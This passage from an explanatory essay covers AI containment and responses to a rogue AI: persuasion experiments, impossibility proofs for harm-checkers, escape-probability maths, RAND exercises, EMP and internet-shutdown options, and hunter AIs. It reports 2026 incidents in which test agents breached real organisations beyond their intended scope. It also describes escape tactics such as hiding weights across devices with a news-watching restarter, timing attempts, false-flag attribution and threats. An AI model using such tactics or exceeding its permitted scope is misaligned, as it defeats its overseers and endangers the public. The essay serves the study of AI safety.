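Later evidence on persuasion is much better, though it concerns political opinions and charity rather than containment. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. They were not told whether their partner was an AI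 or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

The researchers gave the human side every encouragement. They ran a tournament among 1,154 members of the public and invited back roughly the best tenth. They hired 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the policies, and paid them for about eight hours of research. They offered prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still moved opinions further than every group:

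| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with the control group (points) | Additional shift achieved by AI (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by 6.6 pence a person, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

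Hackenburg and colleagues also made the AI write messages of human length at human speed, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It normally wrote 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. The slower AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and across all the groups, those that made more claims tended to be more persuasive. Accuracy mattered less, and participants were almost entirely unable to tell when their partner's claims were wrong.

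This is fairly good news for containment, at least with the AI systems of 2026. Their advantage came from volume, which whoever controls the channel can limit. But a system whose arguments were also better would keep some of its lead.

These experiments could overstate or understate an AI's ability to persuade a guard to let it out. Moving someone by 13 points on a policy they have barely thought about is much easier than getting a trained guard to break a rule. The participants had also volunteered to chat with strangers online and had almost nothing to lose. But the AI had only 15 minutes and nothing to offer them. The effect faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 over the following five to ten months. That matters for an election campaign, but it would not reassure a laboratory, because a guard needs to be persuaded only long enough to let the AI out.

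### Why no program can check every program for harm

People might use a program, rather than a guard's judgement, to inspect whatever the system is about to do and block it if it would cause harm. Alfonseca and colleagues prove that no such program can be right in every case. Their proof uses a result Alan Turing published in the 1930s about the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop or run for ever.

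Turing's result can be proved in a few steps. Suppose there is a program H that always finishes and correctly reports whether any given program stops on any given input. Someone could then write a program C that takes the text of a program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. C loops for ever if H answers yes and stops if H answers no. When C is run on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H reports. H is wrong whichever answer it gives, so no such program can exist.

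The proof about harm works by showing that a perfect harm-checker would do H's job.

1. Suppose there is a program called Harm that always finishes and always reports correctly whether a given program, run on a given input, will harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Nobody needs to know whether T stops on I.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I in isolation, where it can hurt nobody, and then does something that definitely harms people.
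4. HaltHarm reaches the harmful step only if T stops. It therefore does harm if T stops on I, and does none if T runs for ever.
5. Use Harm to check HaltHarm. The answer is yes exactly when T stops on I.
6. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem for every T and I. Turing proved that nothing can, so Harm cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program and could take at least one harmful action. A perfect checker for the machine would then have to check every program perfectly, which is impossible.

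The theorem is correct, but it rules out much less than the paper's title suggests. It shows that no single procedure can give the right answer for every program, but leaves open whether people can get the right answer for a particular program they care about. For example, anyone can see that a program that prints "hello" and stops will not hurt people.

The paper's example of the busy beaver, a very small program that writes as many symbols as possible before stopping, illustrates the difference. No general procedure can recognise busy beavers of every size. When the paper came out, the best known five-state machine ran for 47,176,870 steps, and mathematicians had not settled whether about forty other machines of that size would ever stop. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all of them and confirmed the record with a machine-checked proof. Some six-state machines remain unsettled. Individual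 cases can therefore be solved, but they quickly become very hard as the machines grow, and a superintelligence would be far more complicated than a six-state machine.

The theorem also doesn't cover a checker that blocks everything it cannot prove harmless, because Alfonseca and colleagues require containment to block harmful actions and allow all others. Such a checker never lets harm through, and it doesn't have to solve the halting problem because it may block harmless programs too. But if it can prove very little, it blocks nearly everything, and the AI is little more useful than one in a sealed room. The theorem doesn't rule out a sealed room, and step 3 relies on one.

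The argument also doesn't depend on the system being intelligent. The same theorem applies to phone apps, and Alfonseca and colleagues admit that people run billions of programs every day without a guarantee that none of them will start a nuclear war. They doubt that people could be as confident about a superintelligence, because it is harder to make assumptions about systems that learn. They also think formal verification, the use of mathematics to prove that a program meets a specification, is too limited to help. Engineers use it for tasks such as train scheduling, whereas a superintelligence would take in the state of the whole world. These opinions about engineering are reasonable, but the proof doesn't establish them.

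### Whether a proof could bind a superior mind

The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro drew a much more hopeful lesson from mathematics in *Provably safe systems* (2023). However clever a system is, it cannot do what is mathematically impossible. If people have a valid proof that a machine will never send a message without permission, and the machine matches the description in the proof, then extra intelligence won't help it send one. Similarly, a superintelligence that moves second in Counting-to-21 can't beat an opponent who plays perfectly.

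Finding such proofs would be far too much work for people, so Tegmark and Omohundro would have AI find them. People would not need to trust the AI or follow its reasoning, because a proof is much easier to check than to find, and the checker can be a short, simple program that people fully understand. An untrusted AI could write a piece of software together with a proof that the software meets people's requirements, and they would run it only if the checker accepted the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro also want computer hardware that will not run anything without a valid proof.

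The main objection is that a proof covers only a model of the world. It shows that a certain thing will never happen if the chips, cables and people behave as described. A real chip can overheat, or do something its designers did not know to include in the description. A superior mind would look for a difference between the description and the machine rather than attack the proof, and it would probably be better at finding one than the people who wrote the description.

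People also have to state precisely what they want proved. That is easy for "this program never writes to that disk" but hard for "this advice will not harm people," and Alfonseca and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that somebody has managed it. Proofs could therefore make a box's technical barriers much stronger, and might guarantee narrow products such as software with a clear specification. They would help far less with a drug or a political plan, and there is no proof that a human gatekeeper will refuse to let the system out.

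### What repeated attempts do to a good barrier

If perfect barriers are out of reach, an imperfect one must be extremely reliable to withstand many escape attempts. If a barrier stops 99 per cent of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it stops n in a row is 0.99ⁿ. That chance falls below one half at the 69th attempt and to 0.37 by the 100th, so the system would probably escape within 100 attempts. To have a 99 per cent chance of withstanding 100 attempts, the barrier must stop 99.99 per cent of them. For the same chance of withstanding a million, it can fail only about once in a hundred million attempts. A fast system, or one running as thousands of copies, could make a great many attempts.

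The attempts may well not be independent. The 99 per cent may be the chance that the barrier has no hole at all, in which case the chance of it holding stays at 99 per cent however many attempts are made. But a system that learns from each failure will do better on later attempts, which makes the simple calculation too optimistic.

Another thing missing from the calculation is that a failed attempt can give the system away. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the guards notice a failed attempt with probability q and switch the system off for good. If it keeps trying until one of these happens, then

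chance of escape = p / (p + (1 − p)q)

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, and the guards notice half of the failures and prevent further attempts when they do, the system's chance of ever escaping is only about 2 per cent, however many times it is prepared to try. If they notice just one failure in a hundred, the chance rises to about 50 per cent. A system that understood this might wait until it had a good chance of escaping, although human prisoners have tried at terrible odds when they had nothing better to hope for.

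Adding barriers helps if they fail for different reasons. Two independent barriers that each fail once in a hundred attempts fail together once in ten thousand. But if one person has the authority to turn off both, and the system has a 1 per cent chance of persuading that person to do so, adding more barriers under that person's control won't bring the risk below 1 per cent.

### The breaches of July 2026

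Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that the attackers were probably its own agents, which it had been running in a test of their hacking ability, and moved to contain them. This was nine days after the attack began and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

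METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published an independent investigation in August. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during similar tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic had set up the tests incorrectly, and the earliest incident was in April, at least three months before the disclosure. One of the models released harmful software that ran on 15 systems.

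None of these models was a superintelligence, and METR's account does not describe agents plotting to free themselves. They were working on hacking tasks and carried them further than anyone intended. The incidents are therefore weak evidence that a cleverer system would defeat its guards, but much stronger evidence about how well guards perform. In the formula above, q stands for guards who notice a failed attempt and act before the next one, but OpenAI took days to trace a successful attack involving hundreds of agents. A system with a speed advantage of 10,000 would have had nearly 250 years of thinking time in those nine days.

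The incidents also suggest that containment may fail through ordinary human error. Anthropic's models got out because people had made a mistake in setting up a test, whereas the thought experiments involve a careful gatekeeper and a brilliant captive. Companies run many such tests under commercial pressure, and they will make more mistakes.

### Designs that need no outwitting

Yudkowsky concludes that builders should avoid this contest altogether. His non-adversarial principle holds that an advanced AI should be designed so that it never comes into conflict with its operators. If the AI has an off-switch, the builders should first ask how to make an AI that wants the switch to be there, rather than how to defend the switch against it. A design that works only if its makers can outwit the system has already failed, because the system is then looking for a way past them and is better at searching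 than they are.

It is hard to build an AI that meets this standard. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proved in 2016 that a broad class of learning systems can become indifferent to whether anyone interrupts them. But an indifferent system has no reason to keep its off-switch working and might break it by accident. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed systems that are unsure what people want and treat a person's decision to switch them off as information about it. Such a system would have a reason to let people reach the switch, as long as it remained unsure.

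People can accept the principle as an aim and still favour barriers. Builders cannot tell from an AI's behaviour whether it wants its off-switch, since an AI that only pretends to would behave the same way. A barrier gives them some protection if they are wrong. It also stops accidents, and better barriers would probably have prevented the breaches of July 2026, whatever the agents wanted.

How well a barrier protects people depends on how much smarter the system is than they are. The gatekeeper who lost Yudkowsky's third game expected boxing to work best with systems that are only modestly superintelligent, and thought it took little enough effort to be worth trying with others. The contests in the previous section support him. A head start was often enough to beat a somewhat stronger opponent, and the overseers in the study by Engels and colleagues did worse as the systems they oversaw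 improved. If a system is only modestly superior, a barrier that holds for a few months could give people time to study the system and find its faults while they can still switch it off.

It is hard to know when an AI's superiority is no longer modest. Chess players who could beat a strong program when given an extra knight learned that the knight was no longer enough by losing to the next program. A laboratory that relies on the same box for each new model would learn that the box was no longer enough when it failed, so the laboratory would need to decide how large a gap in ability the box can contain before training a model that might exceed that limit.

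## What people could do against a rogue AI already at large

The obvious response to an escaped AI is to switch it off. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), this works only if people identify the danger in time, can reach the machines involved, and can stop them without causing something worse. All three are usually possible when a model runs in one company's data centre, but may be impossible once an AI has copied itself onto machines in many countries.

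### Why the off switch stops working

Copying an AI is easy because a trained model is essentially a large file of numbers, called its weights. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the top open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and would take a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit connection. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but running it takes only a few, so an escaped AI doesn't need another giant data centre to keep running.

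People would also have to find every copy. If they wiped 990 of 1,000 copies, the other ten could start copying themselves again, and nobody would know that ten were left. Barnett thinks that even a government that had deleted every copy of a dangerous model might be unable to prove it to other governments. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutting down an AI confined to data centres as relatively straightforward, but warns that finding the hardware a rogue AI is using may be effectively impossible.

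A government can order a data centre on its own territory to cut the power, but to shut down one abroad, it has to ask for help or attack. Some of the machines may also be hard to shut down because people depend on them, for example to run a hospital or a power grid.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

In 2025 RAND, an American research institute, ran an exercise called Robot Insurgency to see how the US government might respond to such an AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of the exercise. The players acted as senior members of the National Security Council, who advise the president in a crisis. Across the four runs, seventeen of the fifty players were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. Each run took two hours and had two turns.

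In the first turn, the players learned of a huge cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the computers that control water and power. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and intelligence reports described similar attacks around the world. Nobody told the players who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that AI agents acting on their own had carried out the attack. The agents had since spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

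In every run, the players' advice depended on who they thought had launched the attack. If it was China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help immediately to lock down networks. A wrong guess would have been very harmful, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help.

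A rogue AI could make its attack look like the work of a rival state. Even without such deception, finding the culprit can take days, as it did when OpenAI traced the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face to its own agents.

The players identified some steps that made sense whoever was responsible. They could strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and prepare to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. In the two runs where players discussed what to ask of the public, some wanted civilians to help, perhaps by destroying machines that could become dangerous, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed to end the crisis.

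In the second turn, all four groups wanted to attack the rogue AI but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Many players thought that an effective response might be nearly impossible by then. Their pessimism is partly a result of the scenario, whose designers had decided that the agents would already be everywhere. A two-hour discussion also can't test whether a response would work. The exercise is better evidence of how unprepared the government was. The players doubted that the government could shut down vulnerable machines on a large scale, and they did not know which ones to shut down first.

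### A nuclear electromagnetic pulse

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), another RAND publication, examined three drastic responses in more detail. Vermeer chose options that the United States might be able to carry out alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect, if a rogue AI threatened catastrophe.

The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons at high altitude. The electromagnetic pulse from each explosion creates high voltages in wires on the ground and can destroy the electronics connected to them. Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* recounts that an American test in 1962 knocked out street lights and telephone service in Hawaii.

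The pulse peaks at about 50,000 volts per metre, enough to induce 500 volts in a wire one centimetre long. But a single explosion produces more than three-quarters of that strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Iceland, and a bigger bomb barely raises the peak. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 detonations. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The military would also have to space them out, because the atmosphere takes time to recover after each one.

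The computers might survive even then. A windowless building with metal walls cuts the field to a tenth of its strength, and large data centres may be especially well shielded. Long cables pick up much more of the pulse than short wires, so the electricity grid would be more exposed than the chips. People could therefore lose power and communications while the AI kept running in a shielded building with a generator.

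Other countries might also retaliate with nuclear weapons, since the explosions would look like a first strike. Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all the conditions for success would hold. People would need to cover whole continents only if they didn't know where the AI was. If they knew which data centres it was using, they could cut the power to those instead.

### Shutting down the internet

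Shutting down the internet could stop a rogue AI from reaching new machines and prevent its copies from coordinating, but it would also disrupt banking, emergency services, traffic control and many industrial systems.

One method targets the border gateway protocol, which networks use to exchange information about which addresses they can reach. If the largest providers all withdrew their routes at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But Vermeer thinks most of these providers are probably outside the United States, and the US government would have to take control of nearly all of them simultaneously.

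The domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses, looks easier to shut down. Twelve organisations operate its 13 root servers, and nine are headquartered in the United States. But other servers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. A rogue AI could also use the numerical addresses directly, since the names exist mainly because people find numbers hard to remember.

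Disconnecting the equipment itself would be harder to get round, but there is too much of it to disconnect completely. Networks meet at more than 1,500 exchange points worldwide, and more than 600 submarine cables are in use or planned. Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 to 20 most important exchange points and key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. Satellites, private cables and connections within countries would still carry some. Even at ten megabits a second, a one-terabyte model could copy itself to a new machine in about nine days, and copies that only exchanged short messages would need far less capacity.

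A shutdown would contain the AI without eradicating it, because every copy would still be stored on its machine. People would have to organise the search for those copies without the internet. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, describes how an AI might prepare for a shutdown by hiding its weights in pieces across many home devices, together with a small program that monitors the news. When reports suggested that people were restoring their networks, the program would restart the AI, which could learn from its failed first attempt.

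People could avoid this by leaving the networks off indefinitely or replacing the hardware. Gruetzemacher doubts they would do either unless the damage had already come close to threatening human survival.

### Using AI to hunt a rogue AI

Vermeer's remaining option is to release AI tools that fight the rogue AI on the computers it occupies. He considers two kinds, digital vermin and hunter/killer AI.

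Digital vermin would break into computers, copy themselves and use up processing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. They could hinder it without having to find it. But they would have to keep changing themselves to avoid deletion, and Vermeer is unsure that they could keep up with a capable opponent. People would want a built-in switch to turn them off after the crisis, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it first. Vermeer therefore treats the switch as optional, though without it the vermin might outlast the rogue AI.

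A hunter/killer AI would search for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. It would need to be good at breaking into computers, a skill Vermeer assumes people could give it because the rogue AI would already have it. It would also have to defeat an opponent that adapts, while remaining under human control or being effectively aligned. Vermeer worries that these last requirements may be incompatible, because an AI independent enough to defeat the rogue AI may be too independent for people to control.

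Most forms of control either slow an AI down or restrict what it can do. If a person had to approve each of the hunter's deletions and took a minute to decide, a rogue AI that thinks 10,000 times faster than a person would get the equivalent of about a week of thinking time while the hunter waited. The controllers could instead set rules in advance, such as letting the hunter delete files on office computers but not on hospital ones. A rogue AI that worked out the rule could move to the hospital computers. Another AI could supervise the hunter at machine speed, but Vermeer thinks such guardrails might also leave the hunter unable to compete.

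Without such restrictions, people might be unable to stop the hunter afterwards. If it had copied itself onto thousands of machines in many countries, switching it off could be as hard as switching off the rogue AI. It would also be breaking into computers owned by other people and governments, who might treat this as an attack. Vox compares the idea to Australia's introduction of cane toads in the 1930s to eat beetles. The toads did little to reduce the beetles but killed many other animals, and still cause damage today. The rogue AI might also take over the hunter and use it for its own purposes.

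However, the hunter could have a large advantage in computing power. People could give it whole data centres, while a rogue AI would probably have to scavenge for computing power on scattered machines whose owners were trying to keep it out. Vermeer thinks this might make up for the restrictions that keep the hunter under control, assuming that an AI's abilities depend on its computing power. That seems plausible, since more chips would let people run more copies of the hunter and let each copy think for longer.

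The size of this advantage would depend on how early people respond, because the rogue AI might take over data centres. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. Computing power would also help the hunter more in fighting for control of a machine than in searching for copies of the rogue AI. The hunter couldn't delete a copy on a computer it couldn't reach, even with a hundred times the rogue AI's computing power.

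Using data centres might also make the hunter easier to control. Its builders could keep it in a few buildings that they can switch off, and let it send out only small, simple programs to clean infected machines, which people could check more easily than the hunter itself. But this design needs a working network, so it would conflict with an internet shutdown, and the rogue AI might attack the buildings.

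The order in which people use these measures therefore matters. Vermeer suggests they could release AI tools first, then restrict the internet to limit further spread, and keep nuclear pulses as a last resort. Gruetzemacher would rather start by cutting off the networks, computers and power that the rogue AI depends on, because a hunter can't do this quickly, and then use hunters to remove what is left. This approach might allow closer supervision, since a hunter clearing isolated machines can wait for approval more safely than one chasing an AI that is still spreading. But Gruetzemacher thinks the hunter would probably still need to be as unconstrained as its target.

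Alignment is another way to resolve the dilemma. An aligned hunter AI could act independently and would still stop when people asked it to, but its builders would find its alignment especially hard to check during a crisis.

Vermeer concludes that AI tools are more likely to work than the other two options, though he calls them highly speculative. Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told Vox that he broadly agreed with the paper but was even more sceptical about using AI to keep AI in check. Vermeer thinks an extinction-level AI catastrophe is unlikely, but says "we have only bad options left to us" if a malevolent AI has spread around the world. Because none of the options is reliable, he puts the most weight on preventing such a crisis.

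### Local measures, deterrence and bargaining

This bleak conclusion covers only a worst case and a few possible responses to it. Vermeer leaves out local measures, such as dividing up a network or cutting the power to a data centre, and attempts to deter, coerce or persuade a rogue AI, though he says these would probably be critical parts of a wider strategy.

Local measures are most promising soon after an escape. Gruetzemacher describes a short period after a capable AI escapes when it still depends on computers that people can identify. Cutting off one data centre then might end an incident that no global measure could end a month later.

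People have to notice an AI's escape quickly and be willing to act. After the July 2026 attack, OpenAI introduced a system in which an AI monitors its agents' thinking and alerts staff to danger, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Staff must then pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but that is the company's own claim about an incident it had already studied. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials of each. The monitoring caught eight of the attacks in every trial and missed 20 in every trial. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, so officials could lose time arguing about whether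 they were in an emergency.

Chips that run only with valid authorisation might help people stop copies they cannot find. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed such chips in 2024. Axios reports that existing versions would need better protection against tampering, and that countries with access to advanced chips would have to agree to use them. Two members of the US Congress have introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require leading AI companies to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), published by Rep. Lieu's office. A company's switch could help before or soon after an escape, but it may not work on copies running on someone else's machines.

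Deterrence could work only on an AI that considers the consequences of its actions and believes people will carry out their threats. Gruetzemacher argues that backup systems and credible shutdown plans would make a takeover riskier for the AI, which might then decide against it. But an AI that expected its builders to replace it soon might take the risk anyway.

To bargain with a rogue AI, people would need to know what it wanted and have a way to communicate with it. The players in RAND's exercise had neither and asked for a better understanding of the AI's motives. If an AI wanted something harmless, such as more digits of pi, people could offer it a supercomputer in return for deleting its copies everywhere else, but they would have to trust that it had deleted them all.

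## The case for defending with an aligned AI

People would do badly against a rogue AI mainly because they are slower and less skilled. According to the fourth premise, they could compensate for this by using an AI of comparable power. People proposed this before any AI could do it, and it was one of the reasons for founding OpenAI.

### Good AIs against bad ones

At a dinner in 2015, Sam Altman and Elon Musk discussed whether the world would be safer with a few AI systems controlled by big corporations or with many independent ones, according to an account quoted in *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (Greenspun, 2023). They decided that many would be safer, because good AIs could work together to stop bad ones, much as people do.

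When OpenAI launched, the journalist Steven Levy asked whether its founders would be helping any "Dr. Evil" who used their work. Sam Altman answered that humanity keeps its worst members in check because most people are good, and that "many, many AIs" would probably stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He was more worried about a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else, since nothing could counteract it if it went wrong.

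The blogger Scott Alexander replied within a week in *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015). He thought Dr. Evil was the wrong person to worry about, because having anyone at all in control of the first superintelligence would be better than we have a right to expect. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI until it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who has the advantage because he skips the tests to finish first. If Dr. Good also publishes his research, as OpenAI then planned to do, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch on a superintelligence while Dr. Good is still testing.

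How much this matters depends on how suddenly AI improves. Alexander accepted that slow progress would probably produce many AIs of similar ability, and that OpenAI's plan made the most sense in that case. But if one AI went from the level of a cow to far above human level in a month, which he called a hard takeoff, no other AI would have time to catch up and restrain it. Ilya Sutskever, another of OpenAI's founders, agreed. He wrote in an email, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that if a hard takeoff occurred and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware. He expected OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building AI.

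*A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, another reply to Alexander, argues that a fast takeoff is unlikely because an AI has to interact with the world to gain knowledge. It adds that governments, helped by other AIs, could detect secret AI projects by the resources they use. The detection argument is more convincing for a company training a new model than for an escaped copy, which needs only a few chips.

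So far, AI has developed more as Altman hoped than as Alexander feared. In July 2026 Fortune reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Musk's xAI had all released new models within a month. No company has had a superintelligence while its rivals' AIs were far less capable. That could still change if one company's AI began to speed up its own development much more than its rivals' AIs did.

In a Facebook post that he labelled as not really serious, the AI scientist Yann LeCun described how a good AI could defeat a bad one (reproduced in Muehlhauser, 2016, *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*). If somebody ever built a malevolent general AI, he wrote, people could build a narrow AI whose only purpose was to destroy it. He argued that with equal computing power the narrow AI would win, because it could devote all its resources to that goal while the general AI also had to use some of its own to take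 over the world.

A hostile general AI could move from hacking to fraud to persuading people, and a program that countered it in every area would soon need to be general too. Specialisation does help in chess, as Leela's knight-odds network showed, but chess is played on a fixed board.

LeCun made a more serious version of the argument in an interview with TIME in January 2024. He wanted companies to release AI openly so that progress would be as fast as possible and "the bad guys always trail behind". He said that if someone built a badly behaved AI, smarter good ones would take it down, as police or armies do. The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have if AI were open source. LeCun replied that many Americans own very powerful weapons even though the police have a legal monopoly on force. His analogy relies on the police being much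 stronger than any gang, so defenders would need to know how large a lead is enough.

### Copying the hostile AI's strategy

Under some strong assumptions, people keep whatever share of the world's resources they already have. The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) sets out an argument for this in *The strategy-stealing assumption* and credits it to Jessica Taylor.

The name comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, for example, an extra mark never hurts a player. Suppose the second player had a method that always won. The first player could make any opening move and then follow the same method, marking any empty square whenever the method called for one they had already marked. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such method. The proof doesn't require knowing what the method would be, which makes it attractive for thinking about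 a superintelligence, whose moves people can't predict.

Applied to AI, the argument runs as follows.

1. An unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and people control 99 per cent.
2. People also have aligned AI that is just as capable.
3. They divide into 99 groups with 1 per cent of the resources each.
4. Each group's AI gains influence by the same methods as the unaligned AI. If the unaligned AI makes money by trading shares, for example, so do they, and the profits go into different bank accounts.
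5. There are now 100 players with equal resources and equal methods. They differ only in what they will eventually do with their winnings, so by symmetry each can expect one-hundredth of the total influence.
6. The 99 groups together can expect 99 per cent.

If the unaligned AI started with 30 per cent instead, the same reasoning would leave people with 70 per cent. Copying therefore protects people's share but doesn't win back what they have already lost. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, said it was unclear to him how people would reach the favourable starting position. He usually worries that companies will fail to solve alignment and deploy their AIs anyway, in which case he expects unaligned AIs to get most of the resources. The argument applies best when most AI is aligned and a few systems have gone wrong.

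It also needs several other things to be true:

- Making an AI aligned costs nothing in performance, so that each group gets as much from its resources as the unaligned AI does.
- People can divide their resources into equal shares of the same kind. They can do this with money and chips, but not with a single vital port.
- The total amount of influence is fixed, and nobody can destroy it.
- A method works equally well whatever its user wants to achieve.
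- Every group is willing to use the same methods, and none hands its resources to an unaligned AI.
- People can gain "flexible" influence, which they can put to any purpose later. An AI that wants paperclips knows what it wants from the start, but people are still working it out.

Christiano doesn't think all of this is strictly true, but he calls the assumption a good enough approximation to reason from while looking for where it fails. His readers were more doubtful. Of the 23 who gave a probability that it is good enough to act on, 18 put it below 50 per cent, and the median was 28 per cent. They chose to answer, so they may not represent AI researchers in general.

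People might also do better than the argument suggests, because a majority doesn't have to copy a minority. For example, groups that together hold 99 per cent of the resources could agree to shut down the unaligned AI.

### Where copying breaks down

Christiano lists eleven ways copying could fail and considers the failure of alignment the most important. If builders can make a very clever AI but can't choose its goals, building one is a good strategy only for someone who happens to share those goals.

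Some aims may also be easier to pursue than others. Institutions that pursue a simple measure, such as clicks or quarterly profit, might outcompete those whose aims are harder to measure. AIs with simple, explicit goals might merge their efforts while people are still negotiating over how to share the proceeds. A simple ideology might be easier to spread than complicated values. Christiano worries less about institutions than about AI because people are still much better than institutions at defending their own interests. He expects lotteries and voting to solve most problems of sharing.

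Threats are harder to deal with because they break the assumption that influence is a fixed total. Suppose an AI with 1 per cent of the resources threatens to destroy the world unless it receives half. Those who hold the other 99 per cent can't copy this, since they would be threatening to destroy what they already have. Christiano is unsure how serious this is but can imagine it being a big problem. An AI that doesn't care about the risk of destroying the world could also use dangerous methods that people would avoid. He thinks this matters less, because someone trying to kill everyone is more likely to do so than someone who is merely careless.

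Human bodies and minds are a further weakness. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips could release a plague that harms people but not itself. And if an aligned AI does whatever a particular person wants, an attacker can change what it does by persuading that person. People could protect themselves by living in isolation and talking to nobody, but few would accept this.

People also want things other than influence. If an unaligned AI has 1 per cent of the resources and invests all of them, while people invest a tenth of theirs and spend the rest on living well, the AI will make about 9 per cent of all investment. Christiano thinks this would give the AI a one-time advantage, and that the majority could recover some of it, for example by taxing savings.

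His last two concerns have little to do with fighting a rogue AI. One is that later generations may have different values from ours. The other is that many civilisations like ours may exist inside computer simulations, and he isn't sure what the best strategy would be there.

In a conflict, threats and human frailty look like the most serious items on this list after alignment. Both favour whichever side finds it easier to destroy things. They also reduce the advantage of holding 99 per cent of the resources, because people need most of what they own to survive and the AI may not.

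### Strategies that people cannot follow

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI alignment, raised a different objection in the comments on Christiano's essay. People would want a defending AI to respect their judgement and accept correction. But a hostile AI may use plans too subtle or long-term for people to understand, and a defending AI that does only what people would approve of could not do the same. Wei Dai compared this to playing chess against a superhuman program. He could see that it was gaining better positions, but he could keep up only by handing every decision to a program of his own designed only to win.

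Christiano replied that people don't have to understand a plan to want its results. They could ask an AI to gather resources that would be useful whatever they decided later, and to keep those resources under their control. The AI would then search for good plans the same way a hostile one would. If its users expected their rivals' resources to prove more valuable, they would want the AI to gather the same kinds of resources.

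Wei Dai still objected that Christiano described such an AI as carrying out narrow requests, such as scheduling an appointment or fixing a bug, when arguing that it was safe, but as following much broader orders when arguing that it could compete. Christiano answered that the narrow designs were only steps in training, and that the AI that people eventually used would learn from a still more capable one, but the two did not reach agreement.

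Christiano's reply shows how a defending AI could keep up, but it makes alignment more important. Someone who tells an AI to get her into a strong position and keep her in charge can check whether she is richer, but if she can't follow the plan, she will find it much harder to check whether she is still in charge. Vermeer's hunter/killer AI raised the same problem of control.

### Whether good values are a handicap

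In a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether people with good values might lose even if builders solve alignment completely and without giving anything up.

He thinks people can't do the work as well as AI. But parents who hire a security guard do none of the guarding, and the guard still works for what they care about. In the same way, the AIs that do the work in a future economy could still act on people's values, even if people are useless as workers.

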